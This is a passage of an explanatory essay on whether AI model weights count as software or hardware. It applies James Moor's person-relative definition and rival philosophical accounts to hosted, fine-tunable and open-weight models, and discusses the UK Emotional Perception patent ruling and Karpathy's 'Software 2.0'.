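# Are AI model weights software or hardware? How open-weight release and fine-tuning access change the answer

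## Model weights and the kinds of access people have to them

Model weights are the learned numbers in a neural network, the kind of system behind chatbots and image generators. Together with the network's architecture, they determine how it turns an input into an output. A company that trains a model stores these numbers in one or more files, and people can have different kinds of access to them. On the company's own server, engineers can open the files, run the model and train it further. A customer using a chat window can send questions to the model and get answers, but doesn't receive the files. If the company also posts the files for download, anyone can keep an identical copy on their own computer. The same model can be available in more than one way. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion both through a web application, DreamStudio, and as a direct download, according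 to *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright in generative AI.

The philosopher James Moor argued in 1978 that a program is software for a person who can change it and hardware for a person who cannot. If that idea carries over to model weights, the same file may be software for its developer and hardware for a customer. The developer may change that by releasing the file or by selling fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's weights or adds a small set of new ones.

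### Weights, architecture and inference engine

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it and passes a number on. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), defines weights as the parameters that determine how strong the connections between neurons are. A neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, computes something like *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where w₁ and w₂ are weights, b is another learned number that people usually count among the weights, and *f* is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1 trillion of these learned numbers. At two bytes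 per number, a common format, they take up about two terabytes.

Weights need an architecture and an inference engine to run. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how they connect, and which weight multiplies which input. The inference engine is an ordinary program that loads the weights and carries out the arithmetic. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into datasets, code and weights, with the architecture and inference code both under code. A language model also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into short pieces called tokens and gives each a number. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a model as open-weight only if its developer supplies the weights, the tokenizer, a full description of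 the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input.

To run a language model, the engine uses the tokenizer to convert the user's text into numbers. It passes these through the layers, multiplying and adding as the weights and architecture specify, to produce a probability for every possible next token. A decoding rule picks one token, often with some randomness, so it does not always pick the most likely one. The engine adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. Running a model this way reads the weights without changing them.

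Training does change the weights. It runs the same calculation, then compares the output with the target in the training example. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and each weight then moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.5. An input of 2 gives an output of 1.0, but the target is 1.4, so the squared error is 0.16. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is −1.6. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.16 to 0.66. The same input now gives 1.32, and the squared error is 0.0064.

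Pre-training, the first and largest stage, repeats such steps over billions or trillions of examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with less computing and more human labour. Developers can continue training after that. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks before releasing the weights, and the model's scores in coding and cyber defence went up.

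### Inspecting, running and modifying

A party may have three separate powers over a set of weights. Inspecting them means reading the numbers and looking at the intermediate results they produce inside the network. Running them means having the model process inputs of one's choosing. Modifying them means changing the numbers, or adding to them, so that the model behaves differently from then on. The developer has all three powers, but another party can easily have some without the others.

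Most people who use AI can only run a model. The literature on auditing calls this black-box access, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares it to crash-testing a car without being able to examine the parts. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a hosted product may combine the model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other components, and users can't tell which of them produced a given answer. The provider can also replace the model with a different version, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same until its holder changes it. Michaelov and colleagues note that the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60% when OpenAI replaced the March 2023 versions with the June ones.

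A person can inspect a model's weights without being able to run the model. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) observes that whether someone can run an open-weight model locally depends on the available hardware. A two-terabyte model fits on a cheap external disk, but running it at a useful speed takes far more fast memory than a home computer has. The disk's owner can still read any number in the file or compare two releases to see which weights changed. If the copy is read-only, as an auditor's might be, the holder can only inspect it. Inspection may not yield much, since the same work warns that the internal information of such complicated networks is hard to use.

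Cloud companies sell the ability to modify a model without inspecting its weights. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes one such procedure. A customer uploads a file of examples (Google recommends at least 100 to 500) and chooses the number of passes over the data, the size of the adapter and a multiplier for the step size. An adapter is a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. The customer then receives the tuned model's name and an address for sending requests. No step displays the weights. The customer can normally run the tuned model too, but a contractor could tune it and pass the address to a client without ever running it. The idea is older than these services. When OpenAI was still planning to offer fine-tuning for GPT-3, *Structured access* (2022) suggested that users of cloud models could modify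 them indirectly, with the developer vetting each proposed change.

People can work with a model's weights without holding a copy of the file. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term "de facto white-box" access for an arrangement in which an auditor can indirectly run any process on a model but cannot copy the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes two ways to provide something close to this, either through an interface to the developer's servers or by bringing the evaluators on site. However, evaluators who see enough of a network's internal signals may be able to reconstruct some of its parameters, or in some cases the weights.

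People can also inspect models to different degrees. Some providers return the answer along with the probabilities the model gave to its possible outputs. Anyone with the weights can calculate those probabilities, so weight access is strictly stronger than probability access, which is stronger than plain queries. Fine-tuning access does not fit into that order, because a provider might offer either fine-tuning or probabilities without the other.

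### The ladder of access

A single scale from closed to open is therefore a useful simplification. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) set out an early version with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a cloud or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Bengio and colleagues use seven levels and, unlike Solaiman, include a separate one for fine-tuning through an interface. Five levels are enough to show who can change what. The table lists what each level lets people outside the developer do.

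| Kind of access | Example | Inspect | Run | Modify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | OpenAI's experimental mathematics model of 2025 | No | No | No |
| Hosted chat or programming interface | GPT-6.2 | No | By sending requests | No |
| Fine-tuning service | Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | By sending requests | By submitting data and settings |
| Downloadable weights | Mistral Large 4 | Yes | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes, with enough hardware and skill |
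| Weights with data and training code | BLOOM | Yes, including how the weights came about | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes, including a fresh training run |

Companies keep some of the models they train for **internal use only**. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, and Bengio and colleagues still described it as unreleased in February 2026. Outsiders could read about its results but could not send it questions.

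**Hosted chat or programming interface.** A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and others reach it only by sending requests, either by typing into an application or through a programming interface (API), which lets another company's code send them. GPT-6.2 is a current example, and the developer site that carries OpenAI's *Changelog* has a guide to using it. Customers can choose the model, the amount of reasoning effort and the wording of prompts, all of which OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) covers, but these choices don't change the weights.

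With a **fine-tuning service**, the provider trains a customer's own version of a hosted model on the customer's data. Google made this generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Providers can also withdraw the service. Bengio and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 as their example of this level, and within months OpenAI began to close its self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service in May 2026, and active customers will be unable to create new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

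**Downloadable weights.** Mistral put the weights of Large 4 on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, on 29 October 2026. A developer cannot recall such a release, because copies may already be on private machines. Licences for downloadable weights differ a good deal. In Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight releases, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has its own licence, while K2-Horizon-375B, which appeared on the same day in September 2026, has the standard Apache 2.0 licence.

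**Weights with data and training code.** Most developers who publish weights don't release the training data or code, which is why many writers prefer "open-weight" to the disputed label "open source". With BLOOM, an older model from the BigScience research project, anyone can download all three, subject to some restrictions on use. A group with enough computing power could change the data and train a different model from scratch.

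### Developer, deployer and outsider

The same level of access can mean different things to different parties. The developer trained the original model. A deployer builds a product or service for others on its own model or someone else's. An outsider neither trained the model nor has a contract with its developer. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5 and built it into ChatGPT.

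*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an AI system has caused harm, describes what each party can typically access. A model's owner has the weights, the copies saved during training, the training settings and the data. A company that deploys another company's model has its own logs and prompts, the documents it feeds to the model and a record of the system's actions, but not the base weights. An outside regulator sees inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to access anything more.

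That description fits hosted models but not open-weight ones, because anyone can have a copy of an open-weight model's file. A hospital that offers patients a symptom checker built on GPT-6.2 is a deployer without the weights. If it builds the same service on Mistral Large 4 and runs the model on its own servers, it is a deployer with the complete file, and any other hospital could do the same.

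## Software and hardware defined relative to a person

### The everyday distinction

Most people would say that hardware is the part of a computer they can touch, and that software is the set of instructions it carries out. Philosophers often call hardware physical and software abstract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes the usual view, in which algorithms, source code and programs are abstract, while processors and hard drives are concrete. An encyclopedia article, *Hardware and Software*, adds malleability as a criterion. A machine's state changes constantly as it runs, but its form is hard to change. A program usually stays the same while it runs, and people can easily change it between runs.

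James Moor argued in 1978 that the division between abstract software and physical hardware is one of three myths of computer science. People can understand a program, like a computer, on two levels. On the physical level, a program on a disk is a pattern of magnetised spots. On the symbolic level, it is a text that contains instructions. Moor argued that every program has some physical form, even if only ink on paper. Engineers entered some early programs by connecting wires or setting levers, so those programs were physical parts of the machine.

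Colburn (1999), in *Software, Abstraction, and Ontology*, follows a single instruction from text to machine. A programmer writes c = a + b, which means "add the values in locations a and b and store the result in c". A compiler translates this into three simpler instructions, which copy a into a register (a small store inside the processor), add b to it, and copy the result to c. Another program turns each of these into a string of 32 ones and zeros. Before such tools existed, programmers worked out the digits on paper and loaded them by flipping switches on the front of the machine. Each flip put a piece of material into one of two states, which the programmer treated as a one or a zero. A loading program now does this work, but it still leaves the computer's memory in a particular physical state. Every program therefore has both an abstract and a physical side, so the contrast between abstract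 and physical cannot separate programs from machines.

### Moor's two definitions

Moor first defines a computer program as a set of instructions that a computer can follow to perform an activity, leaving open whether a program is software. The instructions need not be in a form that the computer can follow immediately, as long as there is an acknowledged "effective procedure" (a mechanical method) for converting them into such a form. Compiling is one such procedure, so source code counts as a program before anyone compiles it.

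This definition relates instructions, a computer and an activity. The Mac version of Microsoft Word is not a program for a Windows PC, even if it looks identical to the Windows version, because the PC cannot follow the Mac version's instructions. Something that contains no instructions is not a program for any computer, so Moor's definition of software can cover model weights only if they count as instructions.

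The line between program and computer may be unclear. A program in the language Lisp usually needs an interpreter, another program that translates the instructions and carries them out one at a time. The interpreter runs on a processor, which consists of transistors, which consist of atoms. A student in a philosophy of computer science course worried that this series might never end, leaving only programs and no computers. His teacher, William Rapaport, replied in 2010 that the step from processor to atoms is different. An interpreter translates one language into another, but a processor is a machine, and describing it as a collection of particles does not translate anything. He added that the lowest level of description is not always the most illuminating. A Lisp programmer can reasonably treat the processor and the interpreter together as the computer, but someone writing the interpreter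 cannot.

Moor then defines software for a given person and a given computer system. It consists of the programs that can run on the system and that "contain instructions the person can change". Hardware is the rest of the computer system. Rapaport restates this with letters, where C is a computer and P is a person:

- S is software for C and P if S is a program for C, and P can change S.
- H is hardware for C and P if H is a physical part of C, and H is not software for C and P.

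A physical part of a computer is therefore hardware for a person if it isn't a program for that computer or if that person can't change it. A cooling fan is hardware because it isn't a program. A program in the computer's memory is also hardware for a user who can't change it.

Rapaport gives the example of a Java program that runs on his own computer. It is software for the programmer who wrote it, but hardware for Rapaport if he doesn't know Java or has no access to the program. He would overcome the first obstacle by taking a Java course, and might overcome the second with a password. The word "can" in Moor's definition covers both skill and access, and perhaps equipment and permission, without distinguishing between them.

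The definition also mentions only a single person. Large programs have many authors, and perhaps nobody at a bank could change its payment system alone. Applying the definition to a team or company seems natural, but it goes beyond what Moor wrote.

Changing a program is different from replacing it. Suber (1988), in *What is Software?*, points out that users can swap one disk for another, but they can do the same with light bulbs and disk drives. Being able to replace a program shows that the machine is programmable, but Moor's definition requires that the person be able to change the program's own instructions. A woman who installs and deletes apps on her phone every day may be unable to alter a line of any of them. If so, they are all hardware for her under this definition, although she and the shop that sold them would call them software.

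### Applying the definition to ordinary cases

**Firmware** is software that manufacturers build into a device's chips, where users rarely touch it. *Who Needs Software Engineering?* (2001) describes the chip that controls a car's fuel injection. The owner can have a dealer reprogram the chip, so its program is soft in some sense.

Moor's definition gives a more specific answer, which depends on whether the dealer's technician can edit the program's instructions. If she can, the program is software for her. If she can only load a new version from the manufacturer, she is replacing the program rather than changing it, so it is hardware for her but software for the manufacturer's engineers. For the driver, it is hardware in both cases, unless being able to ask someone else for a change counts as being able to make it. This exception matters because people usually change things by paying someone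 else to do it.

In the early days of computing, an engineer could change some programs by moving wires. By Moor's definition, this physical wiring was software for the engineer but hardware for a clerk who only fed in numbers. Vahid, writing in 2003 about computers built into other products, saw a return to those days, because programmable chips were making once inflexible hardware "soft".

Other accounts are harder to apply to such machines. *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* (2023), which deals with computers that use the physics of their components to compute, describes hardware as whatever people cannot change without significant effort. According to the paper, changing the settings of a reconfigurable machine can be described equally well as producing a different physical system or as running a different program on the same system. Moor's definition lets us choose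 between these descriptions once we name a person, provided that the settings are a program.

Wired-in programs may not be instructions that a machine follows. In 1953, the computing pioneer Arthur Samuel gave the example of an automatic dishwasher. Its sequence of washing, rinsing and drying is fixed in the wiring of the control unit, and a technician could change the sequence by changing the wires. The dishwasher arguably runs through its cycle as planets move, in accordance with the laws of physics but without following instructions. A computer that reads stored instructions one by one more plausibly follows them. If following requires something like reading, the dishwasher has no program, and the technician has only replaced one piece of hardware with another. Moor calls wired-in programs "programs", which suggests that he had a looser sense of "following" in mind.

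**A locked games console.** Suppose a console runs only games that carry the manufacturer's digital signature, a code that stops matching if anyone alters the game. The owner, a professional programmer, can play a game and may be able to copy its files to another computer and read them. But if she changes one instruction, the console will not start the game. Because the altered game cannot run on this system, the game is hardware for her and software for the studio that can sign a new version. Unlike in the Java case, her skill makes no difference.

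Whether the game counts as software or hardware can change without any change to the game. If a hobbyist finds a flaw in the signature check and uses it to run altered games, the game becomes software for him on that console. If the manufacturer repairs the flaw, it becomes hardware for him again. It would also be software for the owner on a development console that skips the check, because the definition depends on both the person and the computer.

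Moor's definition of software gives a strange result when a program is too large for the computer that stores it. Suppose a programmer writes a weather simulation that needs 64 gigabytes of memory and keeps a copy on an old laptop that has 8. She can open the file on the laptop and rewrite any line, but the laptop cannot run the program. Moor counts only programs that can run on the system as software, so the simulation is not software for her and that laptop. It is hardware, because the disk that holds it is part of the laptop, and any part of the computer that is not software is hardware. If she installs enough memory, the simulation becomes software, although neither the file nor her ability to edit it has changed.

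The problem is that this definition counts anything on the computer that isn't software, for whatever reason, as hardware. A letter to her aunt would also be hardware because it isn't a program, even though she can change every word. This contradicts the idea that made the definition attractive, that hardware is what a person cannot change.

One repair is to read "part of the computer" narrowly, so that it covers the disk but not the patterns stored on it. The simulation and the letter would then be neither software nor hardware. But the locked game and the unreadable Java program are also stored patterns, so they would no longer be hardware, and Moor's definition was supposed to capture those cases. It seems better to keep the broad reading for programs that can run, and to classify the others relative to a different computer. The simulation is software for its author relative to a workstation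 with enough memory, but only a file relative to the laptop. This restricts Moor's definition of hardware slightly, but it keeps the connection between hardware and a person's inability to change something.

### Rival accounts

Suber denies that there is a line between software and hardware. He first suggests that software is a pattern that a machine can read and execute, where a pattern is any definite structure. A word processor on a disk in a drawer is software although it isn't running, and so is source code that nobody has compiled. Suber sees no reason to exclude a pattern that needs more memory than any existing machine has, or a programming language that no one has invented, because he thinks it differs from the source code only in being further from running. A clever enough person could devise a language in which any finite string of ones and zeros was a meaningful program. People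 can also convert any pattern into such a string as accurately as they like, and give it a physical form. Requiring that a machine be able to read and execute the pattern therefore excludes nothing. By his argument, every pattern is software, including the arrangement of trees in the Yukon and all hardware.

On this view, Moor has mistaken one kind of softness for the only kind. Suber agrees that programs are soft partly because people can alter them, but he says they are also soft because the same pattern can move from one material to another, such as from a magnetic disk to punched cards. A program built into a circuit is much harder to alter, but its pattern can still be moved, and Suber calls such firmware "one of the most important examples of hardware that is software". His account easily handles the weather simulation on the old laptop, which it counts as software wherever it is. However,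 because his definition applies to everything, it can't help anyone decide what to repair or rewrite. Suber accepts that some patterns are ready to run and others would need machines that nobody knows how to build, and Moor's definition at least uses such differences.

Colburn distinguishes software from hardware and asks how software can be both text and mechanism. In one of his examples, the US State Department would not allow the export of a floppy disk containing encryption code, but it allowed the export of a cryptography book that printed the same code. Some writers had concluded from such cases that software is a machine made of text. Colburn thinks this confuses the medium in which software is described, a formal language, with the medium in which it is executed, circuits and semiconductors. He calls software a "concrete abstraction". To explain how the description and the execution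 correspond, he adapts an old theory in which God sets mind and body going in parallel, and puts the programmer in God's place. By typing and compiling, the programmer causes physical changes that match what the text describes.

Moor and Colburn disagree less than they seem to. Colburn could object that Moor has picked out the wrong relation, because the Java program is software due to the match between its text and the states of the computer's memory, and that match is the same whether or not the user can read Java. But an earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names both among the writers who hold that programs have an abstract and a physical side. Colburn explains how the two sides are connected, while Moor asks who can change the result.

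Irmak, in *Software is an Abstract Artifact*, rejects Colburn's concrete abstraction because nothing can be both concrete and abstract if concrete things have a place in space and time and abstract things do not. Irmak compares software with musical works. A symphony has a composer and a date, but it isn't located where any score is, and it survives if a score is burned. Software likewise begins when somebody creates it, and it ends only when every copy is gone, its authors are dead and no one remembers its algorithms. Irmak classes software as an abstract artifact because it has a history but no location.

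This leads to an objection to Moor's definition. If a program has no location, it cannot be part of a computer, so it cannot be hardware for anybody. Moor would reject the premise, since he denies that programs exist without a physical form. But he could also take the objection as a correction and say that the copy of the program on the user's machine is hardware for her. Referring to copies makes the definition more exact, because a program's author may have one copy on her laptop, where she can edit it, and another inside a sealed device that she cannot open. The laptop copy is then software for her and the device copy is hardware, even though she wrote the program.

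Duncan's account is a more serious rival to Moor's, because it draws a usable line between software and hardware without mentioning the user. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Duncan (2017) starts from the idea of a specification, a statement of what something must do to be correct. A program that doesn't meet its specification contains a bug. The program is also a specification for the machine that runs it, and a machine that departs from the program is malfunctioning. Duncan defines software as a set of instructions in a programming language that specifies what an artifact able to read them must do, and hardware as an artifact whose function is to carry out the specified computation.

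If a pocket calculator gives 5 as the sum of 2 and 2, Duncan's account places the fault in the software if the chip followed its program and in the hardware if it didn't. This answer doesn't depend on what the customer who bought the calculator can change. The customer can change neither the program nor the chip, so by Moor's definition both faults are in the customer's hardware. Duncan's distinction is clearly better for finding out what went wrong, but Moor's is better for working out what the customer can do about it, which in this case is to return the calculator. Duncan's account also depends partly on people, because an artifact, as he defines it, must have a community that recognises what it is for. It relies on this shared practice in some of the places where Moor's relies on an individual's abilities.

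Other writers base the distinction between software and hardware on the machine itself. Steinhart, in *The Existence of Software*, holds that software is entirely physical. Hardware is the lowest level of machine in a system, and software consists of higher-level machines, which are patterns in how the lower ones interact, much as a shape can move across a scoreboard while the bulbs stay in place. *The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions) Define the Borderline* defines the border using the bit, the smallest unit of digital information, along with sequence, state and transition. Under either definition, the border is the same for an engineer and a customer.

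### Dependence on the person

The main objection to Moor's definition is that whether something is software or hardware should not depend on who is looking at it. A whale is a mammal even if some people think it is a fish. It seems odd that the same program could be software for the person who wrote it and hardware for the person who bought it.

Moor replies that the distinction is practical and has no ontological significance, meaning that it doesn't sort the world into two basic kinds of thing. People use it to mark out their work. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, programmers may count algorithms and source code as software and treat machine code and the processor as hardware, while engineers who build circuits may be inclined to call many physical parts of the machine software. The two groups can agree on all the facts about the machine and still classify its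 parts differently.

The objection also confuses what a person can do with what the person sees or believes. Moor's definition depends on the first. If a driver wrongly thinks he can reprogram his fuel injection, it is still hardware for him. Many ordinary descriptions depend on a person's abilities in the same way. A shelf may be within one person's reach and out of another's, but that isn't a matter of opinion, and examining the shelf more closely wouldn't settle it.

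Such descriptions are useful because people act on them. Suppose a hospital discovers that the program in its infusion pumps allows too high a dose. The manufacturer can correct the program, but the hospital's technicians can't. They may have to withdraw the pumps, train the nurses to work around the fault or press the manufacturer for a new version. They would do the same if the fault were in a valve. For the technicians, the program is a fixed part of the pump, so it is correct to call it hardware relative to them.

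Given this reply, however, the question "Is the program in this pump software?" has no answer until someone names a person and a computer. That is inconvenient wherever a rule has to apply to everybody alike. An official deciding whether a disk of encryption code may leave the country, for example, needs one answer, whoever is carrying it. Moor himself observed in his 1985 essay *What is Computer Ethics* that the way people conceptualise programs affects how a policy for protecting them will apply. It even affects some of the facts, such as when two programs count as instances of the same one. His 1978 definition doesn't determine whether the manufacturer's corrected program is a new program or the old one with a change. For that we would need an account such as Irmak's or Duncan's.

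We also learn less from being told that something is hardware in Moor's sense than in the everyday sense. Everyday hardware has a weight and a location, and it may wear out. If a program is hardware for a certain user in Moor's sense, we can infer only that this user cannot change it on this machine. The user may lack a password or a skill, and may be able to change the program next week.

Finally, Moor's definition classes a thing as either software or hardware, but how easily it can be changed is often a matter of degree. Suber notes that magnetic spots are easier to rewrite than holes in a punched card, and that circuits are harder to alter than either. A person with unlimited time and a soldering iron could change much of what most of us call hardware. The definition therefore needs a limit on how much effort a change can take and still count as one the person "can" make. A program that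 counts as software under a generous limit may count as hardware under a strict one.

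## Whether weights are programs, data, source code or object code

Model weights are software in Moor's sense only if they are a program, meaning a set of instructions that a computer can follow. A weights file does not look like a program. It is a very long list of numbers, such as 0.0132 and −0.87, with no obvious commands or sequence of steps. Engineers, computer scientists and judges have all had to classify such files, and they disagree.

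### Weights as a program

The argument that weights are a program has three premises. Weights, together with the architecture, determine the machine's output for each input. The inference engine works through the weights step by step, multiplying and adding as they specify. Replacing the weights changes the function the machine performs, even if the engine and processor stay the same. Instructions have all three features, so weights seem to be instructions. This conclusion follows only if instructions alone have all three features, which critics dispute.

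A single artificial neuron can illustrate the premises. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and both of its weights are 1. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is a learned number too, because it is the neuron's bias with the sign reversed.

| First input | Second input | Weighted sum | Output at threshold 1.5 | Output at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
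| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At a threshold of 1.5, the neuron computes AND, because it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. At 0.5, it computes OR, because one input is enough. If the neuron controlled a bank vault that required keys from two managers, lowering the threshold would let either manager open it alone. The engine, which only multiplies, adds and compares, is the same in both cases. Changing the weights can have the same effect. With the threshold at 1.5 and both weights set to 2, a single active input contributes 2, which exceeds the threshold, so the neuron computes OR.

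However, no choice of numbers will make this neuron compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 only when exactly one input is 1. Each weight would have to be above the threshold and their sum at or below it, which is possible only if the threshold is negative. But then the neuron would also output 1 when both inputs are 0. Three neurons can compute XOR if one computes OR, another computes AND, and the third outputs 1 when the OR result minus the AND result is above 0.5. Computing XOR therefore requires a different architecture, so weights determine the function only in combination with the architecture.

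British judges had to decide whether weights are a program in a patent dispute. Emotional Perception AI had applied to patent a system that uses a neural network to recommend music and other files likely to produce a similar emotional response. Patent law excludes "programs for computers" as such. According to *Emotional perception reaches the top*, by the law firm CMS, the High Court held that the trained network was not a program because it applied its own weights without relying on instructions. The Court of Appeal reversed this in 2024 and held that the weights were a program. It reasoned that a particular set of weights makes the machine process information in a different way, according to another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2024).

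In February 2026, the Supreme Court also held that the network was a program, but it counted all of the network's features as the instructions, and not just the weights. The XOR example supports this version. The UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), a summary of the judgment, defines a program as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data in a desired way. Moor's definition is very similar, although the judges were interpreting a patent treaty and had no reason to consider it. (The company still won its appeal, because its claims also involved hardware and so were not for a program "as such".)

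NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026) explains that the company had argued for a narrower definition, under which a program is a sequence of logical instructions, each commanding a processor to carry out a specific function. The company said a neural network contains no such sequence. The court replied that this definition would tie the law to the digital computers common now and leave out analogue and quantum computers. That is a good reason not to require a conventional processor, but a weaker answer to the objection that weights aren't instructions.

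### Weights as data

People who regard weights as data make the same complaint. In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) discuss how engineers could document neural networks in safety-critical systems, and describe trained weights as memory rather than code. Training changes the values of the variables in the engineers' code but not the code itself. All of the executable logic is in the engine. In the neuron example, that logic is the line that multiplies, adds and compares, and the numbers 1, 1 and 1.5 are the values it uses.

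Ordinary programs contain many numbers that affect what the machine does. Suppose a payroll program multiplies each salary by a tax rate, and the rate rises from 20% to 25%. Every payslip changes, but few people would say that the clerk who typed in the new rate had installed a new program. So affecting what the machine does can't be enough to make a number a program.

*Machine Structure Oriented Control Code Logic* (Bergstra and Middelburg, 2007) gives a test for which of a machine's inputs is in control. The test applies to a machine that needs two inputs, x and y, and gives one output, μ(x, y). The first input overrules the second if it has two values, x₁ and x₂, such that μ(x₁, y) = z₁ and μ(x₂, y) = z₂ for every y, where z₁ and z₂ are different. Whoever sets x can then force the output to be z₁ or z₂, whatever y is.

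The tax rate fails this test because a rate of zero forces the tax to be zero, but no rate forces any other result. The neuron's learned numbers pass it. If both weights are 1, a threshold of 3 makes the output 0 for every input, and a threshold of −1 makes it 1 for every input. No input fixes the output regardless of the learned numbers, because for any input, one threshold gives 0 and another gives 1.

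This explains why weights seem to be more than a setting like the tax rate, but it doesn't show that they are a program. The sensitivity dial on a smoke detector could pass the same test, because turning it from one extreme to the other takes the alarm from always sounding to never sounding.

The data view also has a problem with interpreted programs. When an interpreter runs a program written in Lisp or Python, the processor executes only the interpreter's instructions. If weights are not a program because all the executable logic is in the inference engine, then a Python script is not a program either. Bergstra and Middelburg describe a machine on which an interpreter overrules the code it interprets, and that code overrules the data it works on. An inference engine, a set of weights and a user's prompt seem to be related in the same way.

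A defender of the data view can reply that a Python script determines what the interpreter does next, such as making a comparison, deleting a file or returning to the beginning of the script. Weights don't do this in a basic network, where the engine performs the same sequence of multiplications whatever the numbers are.

This difference is real but has exceptions. In many large language models, some weights select which parts of the network process each token, so changing the weights can change which operations the engine carries out. Weights also affect when the engine stops, because they influence when the model produces the marker that ends its answer.

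Moor's definition of a program also weakens the reply, because it requires only a mechanical method for converting the instructions into a form the computer can follow. Such a method exists for a network. A short script could read the neuron's weights and threshold and print "if x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5, output 1; otherwise output 0", which any programmer would recognise as an instruction. The same method would work for a large model, though the printed program would contain up to a trillion numbers.

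But someone could also turn a photograph into instructions, by printing one to colour each pixel, and hardly anyone except Suber would call a holiday photograph a program. The photograph's instructions always produce the same picture, whereas the neuron's produce an answer for each new input. However, a program that only prints "hello" takes no input either. Moor's definition may be loose enough to include some things we normally call data.

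### Weights as control code

Bergstra and Middelburg take a position between these two views. They define control code as code that can control a machine's behaviour, and they describe a program as control code acquired by programming. One of their examples of control code that is not a program is the set of firing thresholds learned by a neural network built in hardware. Once loaded into a machine that has to solve the same problem, these thresholds control what it does, but Bergstra and Middelburg hold that no conceivable theory of programming would count them as a program. They say the same about map data that guides a robot to a target when the robot has no other software.

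Their formal definition doesn't obviously support this conclusion. It says that a type of control code qualifies as a program notation if we can match every code of that type with a program, in some accepted notation, that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. If c is a code for machine M, ψ(c) is its executable form and φ(c) is the matching program, the condition is

|ψ(c)|ᴹ = |φ(c)|

where the bars stand for input-output behaviour. We have already seen a matching program for the neuron, and there is one for any network that an ordinary computer can simulate. Learned weights therefore seem to qualify. What excludes them is the informal requirement that a program must come from programming.

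That requirement has the awkward result that two files can be identical when only one of them is a program. Suppose an engineer works out on paper that a neuron can compute AND with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, then programs it by typing in those numbers. If a training run on another computer arrives at the same numbers, the resulting file makes the machine do the same thing as hers, but it isn't a program under that requirement.

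Moor's definition doesn't restrict where instructions come from, and the UK Supreme Court declined to add such a restriction. According to IPPT's notes on the ruling, *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026), the court saw no justification for a legal distinction between instructions created by a computer and those created by a human. Without a principle like this, it would be doubtful whether the ordinary code that AI systems now write counts as programs.

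### "Software 2.0"

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy popularised the claim that weights are programs with his essay *Software 2.0* (2017). Husom, Nylund and Prillard (2026) credit him with this in *Wasted large language models*. They also classify language models as software, because the models contain low-level instructions that a computer executes.

Karpathy calls ordinary code, in languages such as Python and C++, Software 1.0. The programmer writes every line and so chooses one specific program. In Software 2.0, the programmer specifies a goal, such as matching a set of examples or winning at Go, and writes an architecture that limits the possible programs. Training then searches these programs for one that works. Karpathy describes the resulting weights as code in a "human unfriendly" language, and says he tried writing it by hand and found it hard.

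Karpathy also notes that a typical network consists mostly of two operations, multiplying matrices and replacing negative numbers with zero, and that every run takes the same amount of arithmetic. Other people call weights data because of these facts. Karpathy agrees with them about how networks work and differs mainly in what he counts as code.

In Karpathy's analogy, the dataset and the architecture are the source code, training is the compiler, and the trained network is the compiled file. Weights are therefore closer to object code, the translated form of a program that a machine executes, than to source code, the form that people write and edit. When a network fails on some rare kind of case, the programmers add labelled examples of it to the dataset instead of trying to correct the weights.

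### The preferred form for making changes

The GNU General Public License, a widely used free software licence, defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making modifications to it. A company therefore cannot satisfy the licence by handing over a file that no programmer would choose to edit.

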